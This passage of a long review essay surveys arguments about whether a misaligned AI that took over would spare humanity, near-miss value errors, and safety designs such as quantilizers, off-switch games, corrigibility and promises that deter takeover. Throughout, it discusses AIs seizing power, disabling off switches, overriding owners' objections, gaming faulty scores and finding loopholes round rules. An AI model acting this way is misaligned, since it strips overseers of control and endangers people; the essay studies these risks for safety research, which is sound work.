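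However, an AI that gives people a billionth of the weight in its goals won't necessarily give them a billionth of the resources. Suppose it gives people's lives a weight of 0.001 and its own projects a weight of 0.999. If doubling the resources doubles the value of each, it will spend everything on its projects, because each unit of resources counts 999 times as much when spent on them. If the value of each grows with the square root of the resources, people get about a millionth of the total. Or the AI may want only one thing for people, such as their survival, and it will then provide that whenever doing so takes few enough resources. Much of the dispute about whether slight care would save humanity depends on which of these descriptions fits the AI.

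### Would slight care be enough?

In a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI that didn't care about people at all would destroy them without malice. It could use the energy in living things, and if it enclosed the Sun to capture the light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might become a rival. Soares notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are kept because some people like them. An AI that enjoyed having people around would spare them too. But he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem.

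Christiano replied that Soares should have considered how little an AI would give up by sparing people. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping the Earth habitable would mainly delay the AI's expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. Because the AI would lose so little, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would determine whether it spared people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent rather than 99.

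The two continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano pointed out that people are our only example of intelligent minds, and they care a little about what weaker creatures want. He thinks people would spend far more than a millionth of their resources on satisfying those wants. He would therefore be surprised if AIs cared a million times less, especially since developers train them to imitate people and expect them to seem kind.

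Soares doubted that people care in quite this way. He wrote that he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. His care for fish is mixed up with his other values, and an AI's care for people might be mixed up with its own. Christiano answered that most people would ask the fish and try something else if the fish hated the proposed help, without needing a theory of what fish would want after long reflection. Soares replied that creatures with inconsistent wishes might approve of every step and still end up somewhere they would not have endorsed at the start. A teenager with enough power, for example, might commit permanently to a foolish philosophy.

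Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people and warp them rather than kill them. Christiano found one counterargument compelling: evolution shaped human kindness while people were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent. If kindness were often a disadvantage in training, it would eventually disappear, but Christiano doubts that it would often be a disadvantage.

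Other participants questioned whether an AI's slight care would be good for people. One loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it. Another asked why an AI that was one part in a trillion kind shouldn't also be one part in a trillion cruel, or enjoy having power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with their own, and disputed only the claim that it would be indifferent to them. The worry about cruelty remains, because an AI could torment people with about as few resources as it would need to protect them.

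Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates about an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or it might expect others, such as aliens, to reward it. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI, or several AIs in a race, might be unwilling to delay by a month to spare people. Sparing people might also be such a low priority that the AI never did it. This leaves about a 70 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and is enough.

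Greenblatt then allows for stronger motives, for AIs that want to kill people, and for deaths during the takeover. He expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because people would fight back. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. One commenter who shares many of his intuitions sees only a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AIs would care even slightly about people.

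The same commenter describes an AI that would spare people but give them almost nothing. It loses 1 point for every person it kills, gains 1,000 points for every star it uses itself, and gains 10 for every star it gives to people. With eight billion people alive, it would leave them the Sun but never give them a second star. Greenblatt adds that an AI with a very weak motive to spare people might boil the oceans and keep them alive in a shelter. Christiano's point about the resources needed to spare people gives good reason to doubt that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but it doesn't establish that the survivors would live well.

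### Near misses

In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that a "near miss", in which an AI's goal is almost right, might cause far more suffering than an unrelated goal would. An AI whose only goal is to make paper clips has no direct reason to create minds. An AI whose goal is close to human values might create enormous numbers of them, and if that goal is slightly wrong, their lives may be terrible.

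Tomasik gives two examples. In the first, people write a perfect value function, V, but a cosmic ray or a programming mistake puts a minus sign in front of it. The system then maximises −V and so seeks the worst possible future. The more accurately people have described what they value, the worse the result will be. Tomasik regards this as a toy example because error-correcting memory and checks by independent teams should catch such a mistake. A similar mistake has happened with written instructions, though. In 2016, a Hillary Clinton campaign staffer replied that a fraudulent email was "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

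In the second example, people ask a system to fill the universe with happy minds, but its definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of beings with depression, anxiety or other disorders. Tomasik thinks this is perhaps a little more realistic than the first example. It would also produce much less suffering for the same resources, because the suffering would be accidental rather than intended.

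He concludes that alignment research might make near misses more likely before it makes them less likely. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises nothing at a rate of 0 or 100 per cent and raises the most somewhere in between. With no alignment research, the AI's goal has nothing to do with people, so there is practically no risk of a near miss. Perfect research would leave no risk either, and the risk peaks somewhere between these extremes.

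The ten-part goal from earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose that research improves every part equally and that a near miss means getting exactly nine parts right.

| Chance that each part is right | Exactly nine right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 39% | 35% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

Raising the chance of getting each part right from 50 to 90 per cent makes a near miss about forty times as likely, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent makes one much less likely. Whether the first increase is worthwhile depends on how bad near misses are compared with how good complete success is. Most goals with nine parts right might still be better than an unrelated goal, and then the rise in near misses in the middle of the table would be mostly good.

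Tomasik thinks the danger is greatest for people whose main aim is to prevent something that is already rare. Suppose the future will contain only a millionth of the suffering it could. A system with the goal of reducing suffering can remove at most that millionth, but one whose goal has flipped sign would create nearly a million times as much suffering as there would otherwise be. On this calculation, which he calls simplistic, giving a system that goal does more harm than good if the chance of a flip is above one in a million. The reverse is true of the goal of making paper clips. Most futures contain hardly any, so a system with that goal could make astronomical numbers of them, while one whose goal had flipped could destroy very few.

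People's concern for others sometimes backfires like this too. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, which has created a trade in which hunters trap birds, sell them, wait for the buyers to release them, and trap them again. Hunters wouldn't catch birds for this purpose if people didn't care about them. Tomasik still presumes that human concern for animals does more good than harm.

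He has similar reservations about his main argument. An AI that makes paper clips might simulate suffering creatures whenever this was useful, since its goal gives it no reason not to. One that roughly shared human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony. Such an AI might also misunderstand which things have feelings, and so create fewer beings that can suffer than a perfectly aligned system would. He says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on which kind of AI would cause more suffering overall, and that alignment research has major benefits on many views of what is valuable. He suggests more research on how to avoid near misses, rather than more or less alignment research in general. The case for worrying about near misses depends on how likely the worst errors are, which he doesn't estimate.

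### How much value survives

Between complete success and a near miss, there may be many futures that are good but not as good as they could have been. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that these deserve far more attention. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a future without catastrophe is typically worth 10 per cent of the best one within reach, then the future is worth 8 per cent of the best on average. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

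One scale for comparing futures gives extinction a score of 0 and a future that would come about only if things went exceptionally well a score of 1. A future scores 0.5 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 50% chance of the exceptional future and a 50% chance of extinction. Even a future that scores 0.1 could be wonderful compared with today.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) imagine a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people live in happiness and freedom, nobody fights wars, nature flourishes and animals hardly suffer. They think even this world could lose most of its possible value through a mistake its inhabitants never notice. For example, people might own digital minds and treat them as tools. Or they might give digital minds full voting rights, and those minds, which multiply quickly, might take over and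 discard everything distinctively human. There may be no safe choice that every reasonable moral view would accept.

A goal could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Pleasure, getting what one wants, and goods such as friendship and knowledge usually go together today, so it makes little practical difference which of them matters most. An advanced civilisation could separate them, for example by creating beings in constant bliss that have no friends and learn nothing. Some philosophers would call a future full of such beings the best possible one, while others would call it nearly worthless. A superintelligence with the wrong theory of well-being could therefore pass every present-day test of kindness and still lose most of the value the future could have had.

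Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only about 0.02. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, while the top 0.1 per cent score at least 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures score at least half that.

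As with Soares's conditions for survival, the factors are probably correlated, so good futures may be less rare than this. If all five factors always had the same value as each other, the average score would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, and about 13 per cent of futures would achieve at least half the score of the best one in a thousand. Multiplying the factors may also be the wrong model for many goods, as with the future without music. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that people should prefer a 60 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to the certainty of any one of many wonderful futures.

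*Beyond Existential Risk* argues against sorting futures into excellent ones and worthless ones, even if value is this easy to lose. It criticises a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). The rule makes sense if almost every future is worth either close to nothing or close to the maximum, because nothing other than that probability is then worth changing. The paper considers three reasons to think that futures divide this way.

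One argument is that any good enough civilisation might gradually improve until it is close to the best. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it so that he doesn't change his mind. A superintelligence that protects a partly correct goal would be in a similar position.

There may also be a limit to how good a future can be, so that a common-sense utopia would already be close to it. This is appealing, but it is much harder to believe that there is a limit to how bad a future can be. A solar system full of beings in agony seems about ten times worse if there are ten times as many of them. If badness has no limit, bad futures would differ enormously in value.

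The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, in which case a goal that was only nearly right would produce almost nothing of value by comparison. The paper concludes that nobody knows whether the best use is that much better. One survey provides a little evidence that it is, since more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceptions of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the stimuli that cause them, and pleasure may work the same way.

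Even if the best use of resources is thousands of times better than other uses, different groups might divide the universe between them. If a group with a tenth of the resources uses them in the best way, the future is worth about a tenth of the maximum, as long as the other groups don't create anything terrible. In the toy model with five factors, futures can also score 0.01, 0.1 or 0.3. Higher scores are rarer, and there is no cluster of excellent futures.

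If intermediate futures are possible, concentrating only on preventing catastrophe can do harm. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that terrorists will kill everyone with a biological weapon. A world government would prevent this but make every later year 5 per cent less valuable. On average, the future is worth 0.99 of its potential without the government and 0.95 with it, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government. The same calculation applies to a superintelligence that reliably protects people but has a slightly wrong goal that nobody can ever change.

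The choice of scale also affects the dispute about an AI that cares only slightly about people. If value grows in proportion to resources, an AI that leaves people a billionth of the universe destroys almost all value, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this a tragedy on a cosmic scale. If a good life for everyone now alive is already close to the best possible outcome, the same AI does very little harm. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant says most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Soares suspects most people would change their minds on reflection.

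### Differences between people

People's values also differ from one another, and in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether the argument for the fragility of value applies to those differences. The argument doesn't specify how different two sets of values must be before extreme optimisation for one produces a bad outcome by the standards of the other. If any small difference is enough, most people would be as dangerous to one another as a machine that makes paper clips, at least if one of them gained unlimited power and pursued a single consistent goal.

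Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a universe that repeated the best experience for ever, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future. Utilitarians who want to maximise happiness have much in common with those who want only to minimise suffering, and they often belong to the same online communities, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Even people who agreed that only pleasure matters might define it slightly differently, and each might regard the others' ideal universe as a waste.

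Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that people could trust only their present selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. Carlsmith describes this conclusion to show where the argument leads if nothing limits it, but he doesn't accept it and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either.

Agreement might stop it, because after long reflection people might come to want much the same things. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another possibility is that people's selfish desires would run out. Somebody with a thousand galaxies has little left to want for herself and might give the rest to others. But Carlsmith asks why, if this would make a powerful person safe, developers couldn't build an AI whose desires also run out.

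He thinks that a great many people would produce a future far better than paper clips. If so, some differences in values must be harmless even under extreme optimisation, and some differences between people and AIs might be harmless too. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme version of fragility. It doesn't show that any particular AI would be close enough, because people have similar brains, bodies and upbringings, and an AI may differ from all of them much more than they differ from one another.

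Tomasik similarly asks whether changes in human values could be as dangerous as a near miss. He thinks they are probably less dangerous, since basic human instincts seem likely to prevent the worst changes, and it is hard to imagine most people wanting to create as much suffering as possible. But he adds that for thousands of years many Christians and Muslims have thought it just for most of humanity to suffer eternal torture.

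## Can a system be built so that errors in its goal do little harm?

A slightly wrong goal does the most damage when a system pursues it as hard as it can, never doubts it, and can overrule anyone who objects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two remedies rely on people who know what matters and can still change the goal. Other researchers have looked for designs that depend less on people. Such a system might settle for good plans instead of the best one, stay unsure of its goal, accept correction, take its goal from people rather than from a list, or have little to gain by taking over.

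### Settling for a good plan

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the quantilizer, Jessica Taylor's design for limiting how hard a system optimises. A quantilizer starts with the actions a person might ordinarily take, each weighted by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks these actions by its value function, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to the original weights. If q is 1, it imitates people, and if q is close to 0, it takes the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

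An engineer running a power station is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, one of which would destroy the station, so the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. If a faulty value function ranks that plan first, a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with q set to 0.01 picks at random from the 100 highest-ranked plans, so its chance of choosing the disastrous one is 1 in 100. In general, a quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level, here 100 times. This limit holds however wrong the value function is, and a quantilizer never does anything that a person would never do.

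The railway agent described earlier, which wrongly scored a crash highest, shows the effect of lowering q. Ordinary behaviour again has a 1 per cent chance of a crash.

| Fraction of ordinary behaviour kept (q) | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 0.34 | 3% | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0 |

Keeping about a third of ordinary behaviour works best, but designers could calculate that fraction only if they knew how common crashes were. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this problem of how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk.

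Quantilizers also pass over extraordinarily good plans. If the scores of ordinary plans were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would average 99.5, close to the maximum. But if only one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, the quantilizer would choose that plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. Its results would be roughly what people could get by collecting a hundred ordinary plans and using the best one. That might be very useful, but people hope a superintelligence will find plans that nobody would have thought of.

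Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how large the errors in the goal can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports results for a proxy whose score is the true value plus an error. If very high true values are more common than very large errors, pushing the score up keeps helping. As large errors become more common, extra optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. For example, a university that admits the applicants with the highest marks does well if markers make only small mistakes, but if one mark in a thousand has an extra zero, the applicants at the top of the list are there because of clerical errors. Designers may not know which situation they are in, because testing can miss the largest errors.

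The limit on harm also depends on conditions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) separates an action's value into the part the value function counts and a hidden part. No strategy can guarantee a better result than quantilization if there is a limit to how good the hidden part can be, but without that limit the guarantee disappears. Suppose half of what a hospital's doctors ordinarily do has a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half has a hidden harm of 1,000. The two cancel, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. But if the value function ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer will choose only from that half.

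Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. A car that should have driven to a finishing line scored points for being far to the right. A robot that should have hopped forward scored points for leaning forward. A pinball player could score for ever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that maximised the score exploited the fault every time, and the quantilizers did better. However, imitating human players worked somewhat better than the quantilizers on the car and pinball tasks. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only on the hopping task, and it was the one that copied the best 1 per cent of attempts. These results support limiting how hard a system pursues a faulty score, but they give less reason to pursue the score at all instead of relying on imitation.

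Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make a series of decisions. If robbing a bank takes ten steps, and people take the necessary step 1 per cent of the time at each point, they would complete all ten by chance once in 10²⁰ attempts. But a quantilizer with q at 0.01 takes every step and robs the bank if its value function ranks each one first. Choosing from the best 1 per cent of complete ten-step plans instead would restore the limit on harm, but leave much less room for improvement at each step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but it treats the hidden harm as a penalty within the system's reward.

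A quantilizer's safety depends on the probabilities it starts with, not just on choosing at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizing among the decision rules in its results on power-seeking, but its quantilizer starts by treating all options as equally likely, while Taylor's starts with probabilities that make seizing power very unlikely. MIRI makes a similar point about the risk that a quantilizer might hand its decisions to a maximiser. A quantilizer that imitates people would avoid this if people rarely do it, but the protection would be weaker if it were imitating people whose job was to build maximisers.

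### Letting people decide

A system that doesn't know what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. Suppose a gardening robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that felling a tree would please the owner (worth +10) and a 40 per cent chance that it would upset her (worth −20). Acting without asking has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows what she wants, she will allow the felling only when it is worth +10, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

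The robot asks because the owner's answer gives it information, so it has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident or she becomes less reliable. If she makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, the robot should stop asking once it is more than about 97 per cent sure that felling the tree is right. This does no harm if its confidence is justified. A doctor, for example, doesn't need to ask whether a patient wants to keep breathing.

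But the robot may be confident because it never considered the right answer. Suppose it has only two theories, that the owner likes sun and that she likes shade, and starts out thinking them equally likely. In fact she likes sun, but she loves this tree because her father planted it. She opens the curtains, sits in the brightest corner and plants tomatoes. If each of her actions is twice as likely if she likes sun as if she likes shade, after ten actions the robot is 99.9 per cent sure that she likes sun and that she would be glad to lose the tree.

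She now runs out and tells it to stop. The sun theory gives a 5 per cent chance that she would object, by mistake, and the shade theory gives a 95 per cent chance. Her objection therefore cuts the odds in favour of the sun theory by a factor of 19, but the robot is still 98 per cent sure of that theory and fells the tree. It would take three independent objections to stop it, or five if it had watched her do twenty things instead of ten. The more it observes, the less her objections affect what it does, even though both its theories are wrong.

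Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference is that a system that defers in order to learn will stop deferring when it has nothing left to learn. Designers could add the possibility that all of the system's theories about its goal are wrong, but the system would then need a way to rate each action if that were true. They could also program it to assume that its owner never makes mistakes, but then it would obey anyone who reached the controls, even a toddler.

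Private information makes deference harder to guarantee, even if the list of theories is complete. In Garber and colleagues' later version of the game, the person and the robot each know things that the other doesn't. The robot might know that the tree's roots are about to break a gas pipe. If it can't explain this in time, it may do better by acting without permission, even if it shares the owner's goals.

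### Accepting correction

A corrigible system wants to accept correction, regardless of how much it has left to learn. Christiano has argued that corrigibility is easier to aim at than the right values because errors in it tend to shrink, much as a ball in a wide basin rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. A system with slightly wrong values would protect the error, but a roughly corrigible one wants people to understand it and stay in charge, so it will point out its own faults, including any in its corrigibility, and help people fix them.

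The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, applies this idea to systems that follow instructions. Developers would first train AIs that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. They would ask these AIs to build systems that can be trusted with 24-month tasks, then ask those systems to build successors that can also be trusted in fields such as diplomacy. The 12-month AIs could work together to supervise a more capable successor. They could also have it forecast past events without showing it the outcomes.

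None of the early systems would have to pass the essay's "god emperor test", which means keeping democratic institutions in power even when able to do whatever they liked. Few people would pass it. The author recalls a kind and apparently ethical friend at university who said he would, if he could, kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Yet someone like that can be completely trustworthy when given a year's research to do.

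The plan works only if each generation makes the error smaller. Suppose the first AI departs from its instructions in 8 per cent of important cases. If each generation halves the error, the fifth successor departs from them in 0.25 per cent of such cases, but if each generation increases it by a fifth, the tenth departs from them in about half. One commenter expects the error to grow, because somebody has to judge whether a proposed change really makes an AI more obedient. He recalls an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as though it was holding a ball, because this was easier than holding it and fooled the human judges. Alignment research could likewise produce arguments that convince the judges without being correct.

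The essay replies that people need to align only the first system, which needn't be much cleverer than they are, and that each later system has a supervisor almost as capable as itself. This makes each step smaller but doesn't show that small steps are safe. A supervisor only slightly weaker than the system it oversees can still approve a persuasive mistake and pass it on.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agree that willingness to accept correction matters more in practice than an exact list of values. They doubt that this willingness would last, because a system that lets people change its goal will sometimes allow changes that prevent it from achieving its original one. They regard the willingness as a kind of damage to the system's ability to steer the world, and expect it to be hard to maintain as the system becomes more capable. The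 older argument that a system protects its goals supports their doubt. Christiano would reply that a system whose main concern is to help its overseers stay in control would have no reason to remove its own willingness to be corrected.

### Safety before the task

Any system that adds everything up into a single score can trade safety for results. If a working off switch is worth 1,000 points and each cured patient is worth 1, a system that could cure 2,000 patients by disabling the switch would disable it. If the switch were worth a million points, the system would still disable it if doing so cured more than a million patients.

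In 2025 the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposed ruling out such trades by giving a system five objectives in strict order of priority. It must defer to people, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid effects that can't be reversed, and only then do its task well. No gain on a later objective can make up for a loss on an earlier one.

Nayebi proves that a system with these priorities accepts correction in Garber and colleagues' version of the off-switch game, whether or not the person behaves rationally. The result also covers series of decisions and any successors the system builds. If the system plans badly or has learned the objectives imperfectly, its chance of failing rises in proportion to those errors rather than exponentially. A value function with a thin spike at the worst outcome lacks this tolerance for error.

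He also prefers a short list because, in his model of how people and machines come to agree on what matters, the minimum information they must exchange grows in proportion to the number of values. Agreeing on five safety objectives therefore takes much less information than agreeing on everything people care about. People who disagree about ethics might also still agree on those five.

The proofs assume that a system has these five objectives and prioritises them correctly. They don't show how to train a language model to do so, and Nayebi leaves open whether this would be practical. He also proves that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program, possibly altered by hackers, will stay safe for ever, though auditors can check short stretches of its behaviour. Another of his results guarantees only that the chance of losing control stays below some number less than 100 per cent,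 which by itself would allow a 99 per cent chance.

One reader of Nayebi's summary worried that a system with strict priorities might never start its task, because in an uncertain world it could always make the off switch slightly more reliable. Nayebi replied that his safety objectives are tests of the next action, not totals to maximise over time, and that a system can pass the first test by waiting for approval. The reader accepted this but said the challenge was to get a real AI to consider only its next action when judging safety while planning far ahead for its task. Another reader asked which objective forbade killing everyone. Nayebi said it was the fourth, since killing everyone would destroy most of people's chances to step in or recover, and that designers could also include it in the second.

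### How human must safe motives be?

A corrigible system may need human ideas of honesty, obedience and harm, even though it doesn't need to want the same future as people. Shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith took up this question in a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a system with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. He also finds it plausible that training will give AIs strange motives. But, as in his case against aiming for complete alignment, he thinks developers need systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, rather than systems with perfect goals.

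Carlsmith compares a system that uses its idea of a cat to sort photographs with one that uses it to produce the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can sort new photographs well even if it works in an unhuman way and certain doctored pictures fool it, but the image it rates most cat-like might look nothing like a cat. Carlsmith thinks that refusing to seize power is more like sorting photographs. He compares it to honesty, since an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining actions on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest action possible.

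Small differences may therefore matter less. Bob and Sally can agree about honesty in everyday life but disagree about far-fetched cases, such as whether an actor is lying when he ad-libs. If Sally is trustworthy in an unusual situation, Bob may well be too. An AI might have a concept of honesty even further from Sally's, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and still refuse to lie to gain power. Its behaviour would be harder to predict, but not necessarily catastrophic. Carlsmith notes that people have argued for the fragility of value, but he has seen no similar argument that nearly corrigible motives lead to disaster.

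A rule against certain actions can still fail if the system looks for a way round it. A system that is strongly driven towards a result but forbidden to lie might mislead people with true statements, or build a second machine that lies for it. Writers on alignment call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, because the system chooses the allowed action closest to the forbidden one. The problem is worst if the system has thousands of ways to take over, since even an honest, law-abiding system might then find one that breaks none of its rules.

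The weight of the rule also matters. If it is too light, the system will break the rule whenever it has enough to gain. If it is absolute, the system may do nothing useful, since almost any email carries some tiny risk of misleading somebody. Carlsmith thinks the rules should have a finite weight between these extremes, whereas Nayebi treats priorities as absolute.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith answers that developers might make an AI more capable only while it has no way to seize power, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. The AI would still face real opportunities to seize power for the first time, but its abilities would not be changing at the same time. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability that could help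 find better methods. Even so, he says that relying on strange motives to keep a full superintelligence safe would be extremely dangerous, and that people should try very hard to avoid having to.

### Asking for what people mean

Designers could also tell the system where to find human values instead of writing them down. Under a "do what we mean" goal, the system would work out what people are trying to achieve and help them achieve it. Under coherent extrapolated volition, a more ambitious goal, it would pursue what people would want on reflection. If a smoker asked for "the packet from the table", a system with the first goal would bring his cigarettes, while one with the second would probably bring a nicotine patch.

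| Possible error | A written list of values | "Do what we mean" | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers forgot a value | Lasts for ever | Goes away if the system notices that people care about it | Goes away if reflection would bring it out |
| People's values improve | The list is out of date | The system follows the change | The system tries to anticipate the change |
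| People want something harmful | The list may include it | The system helps them do it | The system refuses if reflection would change their minds |
| The system has the wrong idea of who counts as people | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| The system misjudges what people mean or how they would reflect | Matters only where the list is unclear | Remains | Remains |
| Training gives the system some other goal | Remains | Remains | Remains |

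Yudkowsky and Soares think an indirect goal would spare designers from having to identify every human desire, give each one exactly the right weight, and allow for moral progress. Designers would still have to make a system care about the right idea of "humanity" and the right idea of "what those creatures are trying to do". Yudkowsky and Soares believe people could in principle meet this easier challenge one day, but that present training methods have no realistic chance of doing so.

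An indirect goal replaces many possible errors with a few, each of which can affect everything the system does. Omitting music from a written list of values leaves the future without music, but if an indirect goal defines "people" in a way that omits children, the system ignores children's interests in everything from medicine to housing. With a "do what we mean" goal, people might notice such a mistake and correct it, if the system counts correction as part of what they mean. Coherent extrapolated volition offers less protection, because the system could dismiss an objection on the grounds that people would withdraw it on reflection.

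The harm from a small initial mistake also depends on where reflection leads. Carlsmith distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The first is that people with slightly different outlooks would still have different values after long reflection. The second is that slightly different final values, pursued to the extreme, produce very different worlds. If the first claim is false, small errors in an indirect goal do little harm, because a system that begins with a slightly distorted picture of people will end up with the same values as one that begins with an accurate picture. If the first claim is true, the distortion survives and could even grow. For example, someone who reads a persuasive book at 20 might become a different person than if they had first read it at 40.

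### Making takeover unattractive

A system with a wrong goal needs power to do the most harm. Carlsmith has argued that the fragility of value is mainly a claim about what would happen after an AI took over, and that an AI's reasons for trying to take over also depend on other things, such as how content it is with a world that people run, how much it would gain by succeeding, how likely it thinks success is, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, and how much it would lose by failing.

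Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If its goals are close enough to people's that it values a human-run world at 99, it will attempt a takeover only if it is more than 99 per cent sure of success. If its goals are so different that it values that world at 10, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. Scruples can also deter it. An AI that values the human-run world at 40 and has a 60 per cent chance of success would normally try, because the attempt is worth 60. If it disliked the necessary lies and violence enough to subtract 25 points, the attempt would be worth only 35, and it would leave people in charge.

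Slightly wrong values may matter far less when takeover is hard. When takeover is almost certain to succeed, even an AI that is 99 per cent content has reason to take over to gain the remaining 1 per cent. An AI with perfect values might also have reason to take over, since it could run the world better than people do. Its values would then make the result good, but they would not prevent the takeover.

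The fragility of value can still make things worse when takeover is difficult. If a small difference in values is enough to make people and an AI each regard the other's preferred future as worthless, an AI that isn't yet strong may attempt a takeover despite poor odds. An AI that wants paper clips, for example, would see little value in a future of human flourishing. People could reduce this danger by promising AIs a share of the future and making the promise believable.

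Sharing power among many AIs could also make a takeover less attractive to each of them. If ten AIs had to cooperate and would divide the world equally, each might gain only a tenth of what one AI would gain by taking over alone. But Carlsmith knows of no strong argument that people would like the result of a takeover by ten AIs any better. Each AI might use its share for something people don't value, such as making paper clips or staples.

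*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers how much people would have to promise an AI in return for its cooperation. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their quantity and believes it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. People would have to offer it more than half the universe, a promise they could hardly make credible. The paper therefore suggests training AIs to care less about each extra dollar the more they have. In its example, an AI with w dollars values them at 1 − e^(−0.01w). This value is almost 1 at $1,000 and can never exceed 1, so the AI would value the entire universe hardly more than $1,000.

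Suppose this AI estimates that a takeover has a 50 per cent chance of success and that people have a 51 per cent chance of keeping a promise to pay it. The promise of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) to the AI, and the takeover is worth 0.5. The promise is worth more than the takeover once x reaches about $394, which is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year.

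The exact degree of caution doesn't matter much. An AI 10,000 times less cautious would want about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be good value for the work of a superintelligence. Too much caution can also cause trouble, because an AI a hundred times more cautious than the one in the example would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than wait for a 51 per cent chance of $394. The acceptable range between these extremes is still very wide, and Forethought thinks developers can accurately reward the right choices between gambles. By contrast, in a reply to a reader of its newsletter, Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

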